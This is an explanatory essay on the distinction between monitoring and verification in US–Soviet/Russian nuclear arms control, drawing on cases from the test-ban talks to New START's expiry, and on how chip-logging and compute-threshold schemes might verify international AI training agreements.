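# Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control, and Their Use in AI Agreements

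## What do monitoring and verification mean in arms control?

Arms control agreements commit states to limit or give up certain weapons or activities. The parties are often rivals, so each wants to check whether the others are keeping their commitments. Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is collecting data about what a treaty party does, from verification, which in its narrow sense is judging whether that party is complying. The United States and the Soviet Union developed much of the practice in their nuclear treaties from the 1970s onward. People who now propose international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted these terms, but often don't distinguish between them.

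To see the difference, suppose two states each agree to declare any AI training run above 10^26 operations. In a training run, computers adjust an AI model, step by step, on a large body of data. Compute is the computing work this takes, counted in operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). A compute threshold is the number of operations above which an agreement bans a run or requires a declaration. Real rules and proposals are similar. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) analyzes a proposed US–Chinese pause in which each side declares its compute and inspectors count chips and audit data centers.

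Now suppose one party's satellites find a large data center on the other's territory, and the other has declared nothing. Power readings and a chip count suggest that 50,000 chips ran for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, that comes to about 3.9 × 10^26 operations. In practice, chips run well below full speed, and outsiders can only estimate how far below. The total would be about 7.8 × 10^25 at 20 percent of full speed, which is under the threshold, and about 1.6 × 10^26 at 40 percent, which is over it. The owner replies that the chips were doing several smaller jobs, some of them for customers.

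Better sensors might narrow that range, but someone with the authority to speak for a government would still have to decide whether two runs that feed into one model count as one run, and whether a run 5 percent over the limit is worth a diplomatic dispute.

Edward Ifft, a veteran of US arms control delegations, set out the usual definitions in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005). Monitoring means collecting data relevant to something a party has agreed to do or not to do. Verification requires "a judgment, made at the political level", about whether the party is meeting that obligation. Ifft adds that in popular usage "verification" often refers to both.

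This division limits what inspectors may conclude. Under the bilateral treaties, Ifft writes, an inspection team may identify an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes the visit less confrontational. It also reflects that a compliance judgment may need information from every available source, while a team sees only one place at one time. In the invented pact, an inspector could report finding 50,000 chips at a site where the owner had listed 40,000, but could not call the difference a violation.

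### Three meanings of one word

Specialists also use these terms inconsistently. Ifft uses "verification" narrowly, to mean the judgment about compliance. But officials and scholars also use the word for the entire arrangement around that judgment, from the treaty's text to the procedures for settling disputes. Amy Woolf calls this arrangement a "verification regime" in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 Congressional Research Service report for Congress. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Mauricio Baker (2023) uses "monitoring and verification (M&V)" for whole systems of states' own reports, inspectors with tape measures and radiation detectors, satellites, and informants. The combined term suits a study of how well such systems have caught cheats, but it leaves no separate name for what a government concludes from the data.

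Computer scientists usually use "verification" to mean a technical check of whether a specific claim is true. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, uses the term in this way, defining verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For AI, the claims might concern the properties of a training run, the results of a safety evaluation or the size of a developer's computing resources. In one method the board describes, a developer and an evaluator both review a piece of code, then run it on a private model and a private set of test questions, and each learns only the final result. This can show that a reported score is genuine. Deciding whether the score amounts to compliance with a treaty is a separate step, which the board's definition does not cover. Many technical proposals for AI agreements, including Yonadav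 Shavit's scheme for monitoring compute, are essentially proposals for such checks.

Nuclear inspectors make technical checks too. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by their neutron signatures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this as a model case of verification, which it describes as physical measurement that trained experts can validate against objective standards. That description fits the neutron reading, but not the decision a government faces when a reading suggests a violation and the other side has an explanation. Woolf, whom the paper cites, treats that decision as political.

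*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors might establish beyond doubt that a developer trained a model with fewer than a set number of operations, but someone would still have to work out whether that limit addresses the danger behind it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A flawless check against a 10^26 threshold would have correctly passed all of these models.

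Even treaty vocabulary confuses monitoring with verification. Negotiators use "national technical means of verification" (NTM) for satellites, radar and other sensors that a state operates from outside another's territory, but by Ifft's definitions these are all monitoring tools.

### From treaty text to response

Woolf breaks a verification regime into five components: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution.

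Verification depends first on the treaty's language, which defines compliance. Besides the limits themselves, a treaty can include what Woolf calls collateral constraints, which make the limits easier to monitor, such as a ban on interfering with the other side's data collection or a rule that all restricted forces stay at specified sites. If a limit is drafted carelessly, monitoring may not be able to show whether a party has complied. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on December 31, 2012, but the parties never agreed on which warheads counted, so each declared its own number. The limit applied only on that date, so neither side could violate it earlier. An AI pact could fail in a similar way. Erben and colleagues find that the AI Act's notion of "cumulative" compute needs clarifying, and they offer guidelines for counting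 it in cases such as training one model on another's outputs.

Monitoring supplies the data for verification. Woolf notes that the United States and Russia would run their satellites and radars even without a treaty, because they want the intelligence. On-site inspections, however, happen only because a treaty gives inspectors the right to visit a facility. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that entered into force in 2011, each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. During ten of these, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, inspectors could pick one missile and count its warheads, each hidden under its own cover. Ten counts a year were too few to give a total for the whole force, but they created some chance of catching a missile with more warheads than its owner had declared, and so gave each side a reason not to load extra warheads.

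Analysts then sort and interpret the data, discard what is irrelevant or unreliable, and compare sources. A new report that conflicts with earlier ones can leave them less certain than before. In the invented pact, analysts at this stage use power readings and a chip count to estimate that 0.78 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations were performed. Woolf expects some uncertainty of this kind to remain after analysis in nearly every case.

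Evaluation is verification in Ifft's narrow sense, and Woolf calls it "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The treaty may be unclear about whether an activity is allowed, and the facts may be unclear too. Political leaders have to decide whether the information shows compliance or violation, whether an ambiguous activity is significant, and whether it puts their country at unacceptable risk.

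If a government concludes that the other side is not complying with the treaty, resolution begins. The government can ask for an explanation through its diplomats or in a consultative commission, a standing body where the parties raise compliance questions and try to settle them. It can also adjust its own forces to offset what the other side has gained or, in an extreme case, abandon the treaty.

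A generation earlier, the physicist Allan Krass described a somewhat different sequence in *Verification* (1985), a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Krass starts with monitoring rather than the treaty's text, and divides the technical work that follows into more stages. The first is processing, which turns, for example, a satellite's infrared image of a missile's exhaust into figures for temperature, speed and altitude. Next come analysis of the figures and then identification, the stage at which someone asks whether the event is a violation. Officials then evaluate how much the violation matters for national security. Woolf puts both questions into evaluation. Woolf also counts resolution as a component of the regime, whereas Krass holds that choosing a response goes beyond verification, and uses "compliance" for the full range of activity from monitoring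 to response.

Krass's finer division has the advantage of separating whether a party broke a rule from whether the violation matters. A government can be sure that a violation occurred but unconcerned by it, or alarmed by a possible violation that it can't confirm.

### Why judgment grows, and where alarms go

Krass observes that professional judgment and political sensitivity increase steadily from stage to stage. A seismologist who studies a record of ground tremors follows procedures that the discipline has developed over many years. Identification relies less on set procedures. A single source is rarely conclusive, so analysts bring in others, and even then they can usually establish only a probability. At evaluation, agencies and political constituencies with different interests have to agree on what that probability means for the country's security. Krass expects people to agree fairly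 easily about the content of the evidence and to have much more trouble agreeing about its meaning.

Krass takes an example from the 1979 SALT II Treaty, which forbade either side to test a modified intercontinental missile whose throw-weight differed from the earlier version's by more than 5 per cent. Throw-weight is the combined weight of the warheads, guidance system and other equipment at the front end of a missile, and analysts use it as a rough measure of destructive capacity. Krass supposes that existing techniques could determine a 5 per cent change with only about 50 per cent confidence, so a measurement showing a breach of the treaty's exact limit could easily be wrong. Krass advises treating such a measurement with the same caution as any other uncertain one. This is scientifically sound, but it does not tell a president whether to accuse the other side.

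Krass describes a false alarm as an innocent event that sets off the monitoring system much as a violation would. Designers can prevent false alarms by making the system less sensitive, but it will then miss more real violations. In Krass's example of communications monitoring, searching for a short list of key words makes relevant messages easier to spot but misses those that contain none of the words. Designers can instead keep the sensors sensitive and filter out false alarms later, but this takes more time and more sophisticated work the longer they stay in the system.

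Suppose that estimates of a run's size under the invented pact can be wrong by up to 30 percent in either direction. To be certain of catching every run above the limit of 10^26 operations, a government must investigate any estimate above 0.7 × 10^26. Legal runs as small as 0.54 × 10^26 could then trigger an investigation. To be certain of never accusing an innocent party, the government must wait for an estimate above 1.3 × 10^26. A run of 1.8 × 10^26, nearly twice the limit, could then go undetected. No threshold eliminates both errors, and only a more accurate estimate reduces both at once.

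Krass says that when designers decide what should trigger an alarm, they have to weigh the military and political consequences of missing an important event against the burden of sifting through false alarms and the political consequences of reacting to them. Designers therefore make some political judgments before any data arrives. The distinction between monitoring and verification is still useful, but it does not exactly match the distinction between technical and political work.

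### The Senate's 1979 report on SALT II

In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. The treaty needed the Senate's consent, and senators wanted to know whether American intelligence could tell if the Soviet Union was complying. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its unclassified answer that October in *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979).

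The committee rated monitoring confidence, meaning how likely monitors are to detect something or measure it correctly. It found that, under Soviet practices at the time, the United States could monitor most weapon-counting provisions with high or high-moderate confidence. Limits on the qualities of weapons were much harder to monitor, though confidence for most of them was still high to moderate. Confidence was low for some provisions. New Soviet practices and concealment could lower the ratings, and the treaty permitted some of those practices.

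According to a footnote, the ratings describe only how uncertain a measurement is or how likely detection is, and "do not suggest the military significance" of the remaining uncertainty. A violation of a clause rated "low" could therefore matter less than a small undetected violation of one rated "high". The committee also called monitoring "only the first step". It wrote that being able to determine that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty would matter little if the United States lacked the will to pursue "an aggressive verification policy".

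Senate sources said the committee drew no firm conclusion from its ratings about whether the United States could adequately verify the treaty, and left each of the 100 senators to decide, according to Charles Mohr's October 5 New York Times story, *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (1979). One source claimed that the word "verification" did not appear in the report. The published text does use the word, but the source was broadly right that the report left the question of adequate verification open.

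The committee's silence on whether the treaty could be verified was probably part principle and part bargain. The principle was that intelligence specialists should measure and elected politicians should judge. But according to Mohr, many in the Senate assumed that the committee had softened the report to satisfy opponents of the treaty, and it had held a special meeting after a newspaper article predicted a finding that the treaty "can be verified". The bargain was possible only because the ratings did not force a verdict, so senators for and against SALT II could sign the same estimates of what American sensors would detect.

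### Adequate and effective verification

No treaty is completely verifiable, as Woolf says, so successive US administrations considered how much undetected cheating a country could tolerate. During the SALT talks of the 1970s, officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to undermine another party's security. The chance of detection depends on monitoring, but monitoring can't establish how large a violation would have to be to be dangerous or how long the country would need to respond.

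Officials in the Reagan administration found this standard too lenient. They believed the Soviet Union had shown that it might break treaty provisions even when the violations created no military risk for the United States, and that the United States would suffer politically if the Soviets seemed to violate treaties at will. Their new standard, "effective verification", required the United States to detect militarily significant violations in time, as well as lesser ones that might call for a political response.

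The newer standard is clearly stricter on paper, but Woolf finds that the two looked quite similar in practice, particularly when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, testified in 1988 that the INF Treaty gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a "militarily meaningful" force for any length of time without the United States getting some indication of it. That is close to the test of the 1970s. The summary of Woolf's report describes "effectively verifiable" treaties in almost the same terms that the body uses for "adequately verifiable" ones. One likely reason for the similarity is that the stricter standard is hard to meet in testimony. An official can argue that a large hidden force would leave traces, but can hardly promise that the United States will notice every small breach.

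Neither standard covers whether a government would act on what it found. Many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s thought that the United States would lack the military means or the political will to respond to Soviet cheating. Some concluded that the treaties were a bad bargain however closely the United States monitored them. Views of which violations were significant also changed. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the administration "saw no need to include detailed verification measures" in the Moscow Treaty, because neither side had an interest in evading it. The United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's, so it would have had no reason to build up its own if Russia had failed to make the promised cuts.

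## How have governments reached compliance verdicts from uncertain evidence?

American, Soviet and Russian leaders rarely had complete evidence when they judged a nuclear agreement. In two of the six cases below, the 1963 test-ban talks and the 1991 START treaty, officials had to decide in advance how much uncertainty they could accept. The other four concern suspected breaches. The cases are selective, and most of the accounts come from US sources, so Soviet and Russian reasoning appears largely at second hand.

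### Three inspections or seven

From 1958, American, British and Soviet diplomats tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the main technical obstacle, because seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, an essay by Goodby, a former member of the agency's staff, adds that seismographs might miss a small explosion set off in a large cavern. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that three visits a year would be enough and that any more would amount to spying. The United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

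In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Arthur Dean (1963), who led the US negotiating team, describes a late 1962 meeting with the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, and how the Americans calculated such numbers. The US formula was one inspection for every five tremors that the instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists had put these at no more than 60 a year in the Soviet Union, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and Washington would have wanted up to 20 inspections if there were 100. Dean told Kuznetsov that recent research might bring the 12 down to between eight and ten. Kuznetsov rejected the idea of a scientific ratio. When Dean asked for evidence that distant instruments were enough, Kuznetsov replied that producing it would only prolong the discussion.

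Seismologists could estimate the number of unidentified tremors, though the two sides disagreed about the figure. Seismologists could not say what share of the tremors inspectors needed to visit. With 60 unidentified tremors a year, seven inspections would cover about 12 percent and three would cover 5 percent. A government hiding one test would face roughly that chance of a visit if inspectors chose sites at random, and a higher chance if they chose the most suspicious ones. Whether a 12 percent chance would deter cheating depends on how much the government would gain from one more test and how much it fears exposure. Dean also argued that three inspections would in practice be only one, because the inspecting side would never want to be left with none and so would argue endlessly about using the others after the first visit.

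The Soviet objection to foreigners on Soviet territory had nothing to do with seismology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes both figures, three and seven inspections, as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Science still had some influence on the American figure, since better instruments would leave fewer tremors unidentified. Under Dean's formula of one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, seven inspections would correspond to 35 such tremors a year. But choosing one in five, rather than one in three or one in ten, was a policy decision.

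American agencies looked at the same seismology and disagreed about a total ban on nuclear tests. Goodby recalls that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara supported a total ban because he believed that the United States was ahead in technology and that a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The CIA doubted that the United States could verify one. By April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not let the United States test below some detection threshold.

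In July 1963, Khrushchev ruled out inspections altogether. The negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which most officials thought they could monitor without visiting Soviet territory. They signed it on August 5 and never settled how many inspections an underground ban would need.

### Calling START verifiable

START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. By the time the Senate considered it, the Soviet Union had broken apart, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had assumed its obligations. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which had reported on SALT II in 1979, also reviewed START. Its 1992 report, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty*, shows how three groups of officials contributed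 to the verdict.

The intelligence agencies could count missile silos, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers with "virtual certainty". They had less than high confidence about mobile missiles in storage and about how many warheads some missiles carried. The Director of Central Intelligence said the agencies could "neither confirm nor refute" Soviet figures for stored missiles. The agencies judged that the Soviets had not run a large program to hide several hundred or more missiles, but that judgment did not rule out a smaller hidden stock.

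The Joint Staff, which works for the Joint Chiefs, assessed how much such a stock would matter and repeatedly concluded that the military risk was low. But the Chiefs declined to say how many secretly deployed missiles would be militarily significant, and said instead that the other side had "little military incentive" to cheat. The committee complained that it would have preferred the Chiefs to specify which types and levels of cheating would be significant, preferably before the intelligence agencies published their cheating scenarios. The order matters because officials who already know what monitors might miss can call that amount insignificant, whereas a threshold set in advance can turn out to be lower than what monitors can detect. The committee also warned that countries sometimes violate treaties for reasons that have little to do with military planning as Americans understand it.

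US negotiators had already helped determine how much the agencies could monitor. They had pressed for permanent monitoring at the gates of plants that made solid rocket motors, but gave it up in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief US negotiator acknowledged that the final treaty gave less confidence that nobody was building extra mobile missiles at undeclared sites. The United States also accepted weaker monitoring of bombers and cruise missiles, partly to protect its own forces from intrusive inspection. Even so, the chief negotiator and other policy officials told the committee that the administration considered the treaty as a whole "effectively verifiable", the standard the Reagan administration had introduced.

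Given the agencies' doubts, that conclusion depended heavily on a judgment about Russia. The Director of Central Intelligence strongly doubted that the successor states could cheat in sophisticated ways during so much political and economic disruption. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence largely agreed, although it worried that Russia's biological weapons program showed the military might be capable of violating START too. The committee wrote that the same limits on monitoring would have prompted "much more concern" if the Soviet Union had still been united and aggressive. The agencies' ratings could therefore have supported a different verdict a decade earlier.

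### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building missile defenses of their whole territory. It allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of each country's territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside a country could track incoming missiles overhead and guide interceptors toward them. In the early 1980s, the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the Soviet border.

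*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) considers the Krasnoyarsk radar a clear treaty violation, but one of doubtful military value. The radar was part of the Soviet early-warning network and was unsuitable for managing a missile defense. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site for convenience. Moscow nevertheless claimed that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included Krasnoyarsk.

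The Reagan administration raised the radar issue in the ABM Treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and publicly reported a violation in 1984. It had little military need to respond but had political reasons to press the case. The radar cast doubt on Soviet compliance with other agreements, and the accusation helped the administration answer critics of its Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile defense that was itself incompatible with the treaty.

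In 1987 Moscow let three members of the US Congress visit the site. They largely agreed that the radar would make a poor battle-management system, but found that its location and orientation broke the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, and Soviet representatives eventually had to concede this in the commission. The United States refused offers to freeze construction or turn the radar to another purpose, and insisted that the Soviet Union dismantle it. According to Podvig and Woolf, US officials also reportedly warned that it would be hard to conclude START, and to get it through the Senate, while the dispute continued. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had made nuclear disarmament a priority, agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar.

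### The red box

START barred both sides from adding warheads to existing missile types. A new type could carry more, but it had to differ substantially from the old ones, so that neither side could evade the rule by renaming a missile. In the 2000s Russia was retiring its aging multiple-warhead missiles, and the only land-based replacement in production, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

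Neither government seems to have doubted what the missile was. Podvig and Woolf write that developing it would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it otherwise could not have. But the United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue the issue, and never formally raised it as a compliance concern.

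The treaty's commission then worked out a way to fit the missile within the rules. Inspectors would normally have relied on functional differences to distinguish a new type from an old one, but the RS-24 and the Topol-M had none. The parties therefore agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red-painted box to the front of its missile container. Both governments preferred this solution to a dispute, even though the box only helped inspectors tell the two missiles apart and did not make the RS-24 a substantially different weapon.

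### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Its inspections ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed the missiles it covered. Each side then relied on its own satellites and other sensors. The United States raised concerns about a Russian cruise missile in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014.

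The case depended on whether two sets of tests involved the same missile. The United States said that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a prohibited range, and later from a mobile launcher to a shorter one. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but barred Russia from then putting that missile on a mobile ground launcher. Russia apparently replied that the long-range tests used a different missile. Podvig and Woolf find that by all indications Washington had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical, but never gave that evidence to Russia or the public. It did share the evidence with some NATO allies, who supported its conclusion.

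The United States was slow to disclose even basic details. It did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, or describe the alleged violation until November 2018. The treaty's commission did not hold a formal meeting on the matter until late 2016. Podvig and Woolf think Russia almost certainly knew which missile the Americans meant. But the secrecy let Russian officials say they had seen no evidence and did not know what would satisfy Washington. The treaty's vague definition of a cruise missile's range would have made detailed discussion difficult anyway.

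The Obama administration wanted Russia to return to compliance, but its diplomacy apparently depended on Russia first admitting the violation. Russia refused and made its own accusations, including that land-based American missile-defense launchers could fire banned cruise missiles. Russian officials had expressed reservations about the treaty before, and the Trump administration was generally skeptical of arms control. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach. It gave notice of withdrawal the following February, and the treaty ended on August 2, 2019.

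### New START without inspections

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two sides had paused inspections in 2020, and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the State Department told Congress for the first time that it could not certify Russian compliance, as the Arms Control Association reported. The department still thought that Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending data on its forces. The United States withheld its own data in response.

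The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), which covers 2024, gives the fullest public account of what followed. The department found that Russia had violated its duties to admit inspectors, attend the treaty's commission, and provide data and notifications. It could establish without satellites that Russia had stopped doing these things, but finding a violation depended on Washington's legal judgment that Russia's suspension of the treaty was invalid.

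The department was much less certain whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit. Satellites and other sensors could not supply all the information that declarations and inspections had provided, such as how many warheads a particular missile carried. The department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2024. It thought Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it "by a small number" at times. But it had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any "large-scale activity" above the limits.

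The department therefore called the warhead count a serious compliance concern, but did not say that Russia had broken the limit. It separately concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten US national security. The Senate's 2010 resolution approving the treaty had required annual reports to address compliance and, separately, whether a dangerous strategic imbalance existed. The department also acknowledged that inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all uncertainty about the number of Russian warheads.

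New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on deployed strategic weapons, as Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. President Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the main limits for another year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The United States did not formally respond before the treaty expired. Russia's foreign minister said on February 11 that Russia would keep to the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later, a senior State Department official said he knew of no such informal agreement, RFE/RL reported.

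On November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limiting nuclear arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Each government can still monitor the others' forces, but no New START obligations remain to judge them against.

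### Does politics decide everything?

The radar and RS-24 cases seem to suggest that politics influences compliance verdicts. The United States spent six years pressing Moscow over a violation of little military value, then let an arguably significant one pass with some red paint. Podvig and Woolf conclude that handling compliance disputes is "largely a matter of a political choice", and that the parties' commitment to arms control matters most. But they also say that clear treaty text, agreement on the facts, and a commission in which specialists can work out technical solutions help.

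The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile show why these conditions help. In both disputes, the accused government denied a violation for years and made counter-accusations. The ABM Treaty's rule depended largely on where a radar stood and which way it faced. Visitors to Krasnoyarsk could see both, so Soviet officials could dispute the radar's purpose but not its location. They also knew exactly what would end the dispute. In the 9M729 case, the United States held the decisive evidence, and the two governments never agreed on the facts.

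This comparison cannot show how much the technical conditions contributed, because the politics also differed. Gorbachev wanted further arms agreements, while by 2018 neither government was in a position to defend the INF Treaty. Clear treaty text and visible facts were not enough by themselves to settle the radar dispute quickly, since Moscow held out for two years after the congressional visit. But they probably made a settlement easier to reach once Soviet leaders wanted one.

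Evidence also limits what officials can credibly conclude. By January 2025, US relations with Russia were very poor, and the State Department had little political reason to be generous. It still reported high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above New START's limits, and described any possible excess as small. Political leaders could decide how seriously to take that possibility, but they had no evidence to support alleging a large secret buildup.

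The selection of cases may make politics look more important than it usually is. Podvig and Woolf chose three cases of possible Soviet or Russian violations. They say their general conclusions would also apply to complaints from Moscow, but they examine none in detail. The one they mention, about American early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, appeared to have some technical merit but never won Moscow a concession. They also note that most issues before the commissions were fairly technical, and that the parties could settle them with an explanation or a change of procedure. Such disputes seldom needed a president's attention, and none is among the six cases here.

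## What could monitoring show about AI development?

Nuclear inspectors can measure a missile or count the warheads on it. A training run gives a visitor much less to look at, because the same racks of chips can train a banned model in March and answer customers' questions in April. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to make such runs visible afterwards. (Chinchilla is a language model that the company DeepMind announced in 2022.)

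The paper's subtitle pairs "verifying rules" with "compute monitoring", although in arms control, monitoring and verification are different jobs. In the paper's scheme, a Prover has to show that its training followed the rules, and a Verifier performs a technical check on the Prover's claims. The Verifier may be a government checking a company or one state checking another. Someone else has to decide whether a failed check amounts to a breach.

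### Logs, transcripts and a register

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and chips hold them in memory while they work. In the first step of Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights that inspectors can retrieve later. A snapshot shows that the chip was working on that model at some point, but not how large the training run was or what data it used. Inspectors can't rely on the snapshots if the chip's owner can switch off or alter the logging undetected.

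The developer therefore also keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough to show how the run produced the weights in the snapshots. Inspectors choose chips at random, retrieve their snapshots and ask for the record of the training run that produced them. Recomputing a whole run would take about as much compute as the run itself, so inspectors recompute only parts of it. They start from one saved version of the model, apply the recorded data and settings, and check whether the result matches the next saved version. If it does, the record is probably genuine, and they can use it to determine how much compute the run used and whether the training followed the rules.

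Developers would want to keep their weights, data and settings secret throughout, and Shavit designed the scheme to allow this. The recomputation must run on machines that both sides trust, and inspectors should learn only whether the check succeeded.

Finally, Shavit would track chips from the factory onward and keep a directory of who owns them, so that inspectors know which chips exist and can sample from them. Without these records, a developer could collect thousands of unlisted chips and never face an inspection.

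Shavit assumes that dangerous training needs large numbers of specialized chips. The scheme deliberately excludes consumer devices, so it would miss a training run on gaming computers. In 2023 nobody had built the system. Chips did not keep these logs, no complete directory of chip owners existed, and researchers had no reliable way to stop a developer from inventing a plausible record for a run that never happened. Computer scientists call the underlying problem "proof-of-learning", and Shavit's scheme requires solving a new variant of it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting fake code and data as an open research problem.

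### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, 1,000 of them (1 percent) were used in a forbidden run, and inspecting any one of those 1,000 would reveal the run. The probability that a random sample of 300 chips includes none of the 1,000 is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent. Inspecting the sample would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of revealing the run.

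In general, if M chips out of N took part, the number to inspect for a detection probability p is about log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N). Baker gives this as a close variant of Shavit's formula. For a given p, the number depends on the share of chips involved. If the same 1,000 chips sat among a million, a sample of 300 would find one only 26 percent of the time, and inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 95 percent.

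A developer could also try using a tenth as many chips for ten times as long. Suppose the original run took a month and inspectors draw 300 chips every month. Each draw now has only a 26 percent chance of finding the run, but ten draws together again reach 95 percent. The developer still benefits because inspectors may not find the run until it is nearly over.

According to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for a similar chance of detection, 90 to 95 percent, when it checks whether a state has diverted the most sensitive nuclear material from a declared site.

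These percentages apply only to chips in the register. If a smuggler supplied the 1,000 chips and nobody listed them, the chance of finding one is zero, even if inspectors check all 100,000 registered chips. If half of the 1,000 are listed, the chance of finding at least one with a sample of 300 is about 78 percent. The chance is the same if all 1,000 are listed but someone has erased the logs of half of them without trace.

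### What nuclear monitoring caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have long had to both check what states declare and find what they hide. Baker reviewed their record under three kinds of treaties. Nonproliferation treaties, chiefly the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, commit most states never to acquire nuclear weapons. Members report their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the reports. The American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia relied first on satellites and later also on declarations and inspections. Test bans rely on distant sensors, including an international network of about 300 stations that detect sound waves, tremors and radioactive particles.

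Baker finds that the strongest widely used system in each family has had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but there have been few attempts to defeat these systems. The clearest trial has been of the network of stations, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. In the bilateral treaties with extensive inspections, Baker counts one allegation of serious secret cheating, over the Russian missile that ended the INF Treaty. The United States made that allegation about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Baker still tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, partly because the missile may not have been recognizable as a violation until late in its testing.

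Older nonproliferation safeguards concentrated on declared sites, and they failed. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued weapons through secret facilities while subject to them. Iraq did some of its work in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the IAEA learned of the program only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Experts who have tried to explain the gap say the negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought few states could master the technology, and believed no government would let inspectors roam its territory.

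After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated supplementary agreements called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location, with some qualifications. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons program while applying one. Inspectors there found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites, and other governments had told them about at least some of these. Tips from intelligence agencies also led the IAEA to secret sites in Syria and North Korea. The IAEA has no equally thorough method of its own for finding such sites. A register of chips will have the same problem, because checking the listed sites doesn't reveal unlisted ones.

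### Could AI monitoring follow the nuclear path?

Baker suggests that monitoring could verify compliance with rules on AI training that needs large numbers of specialized chips, if governments and companies make two preparations. They need affordable ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data or creating security holes. They also need an initial monitoring system, even an incomplete one, with legal powers that let them expand it quickly once the political will exists.

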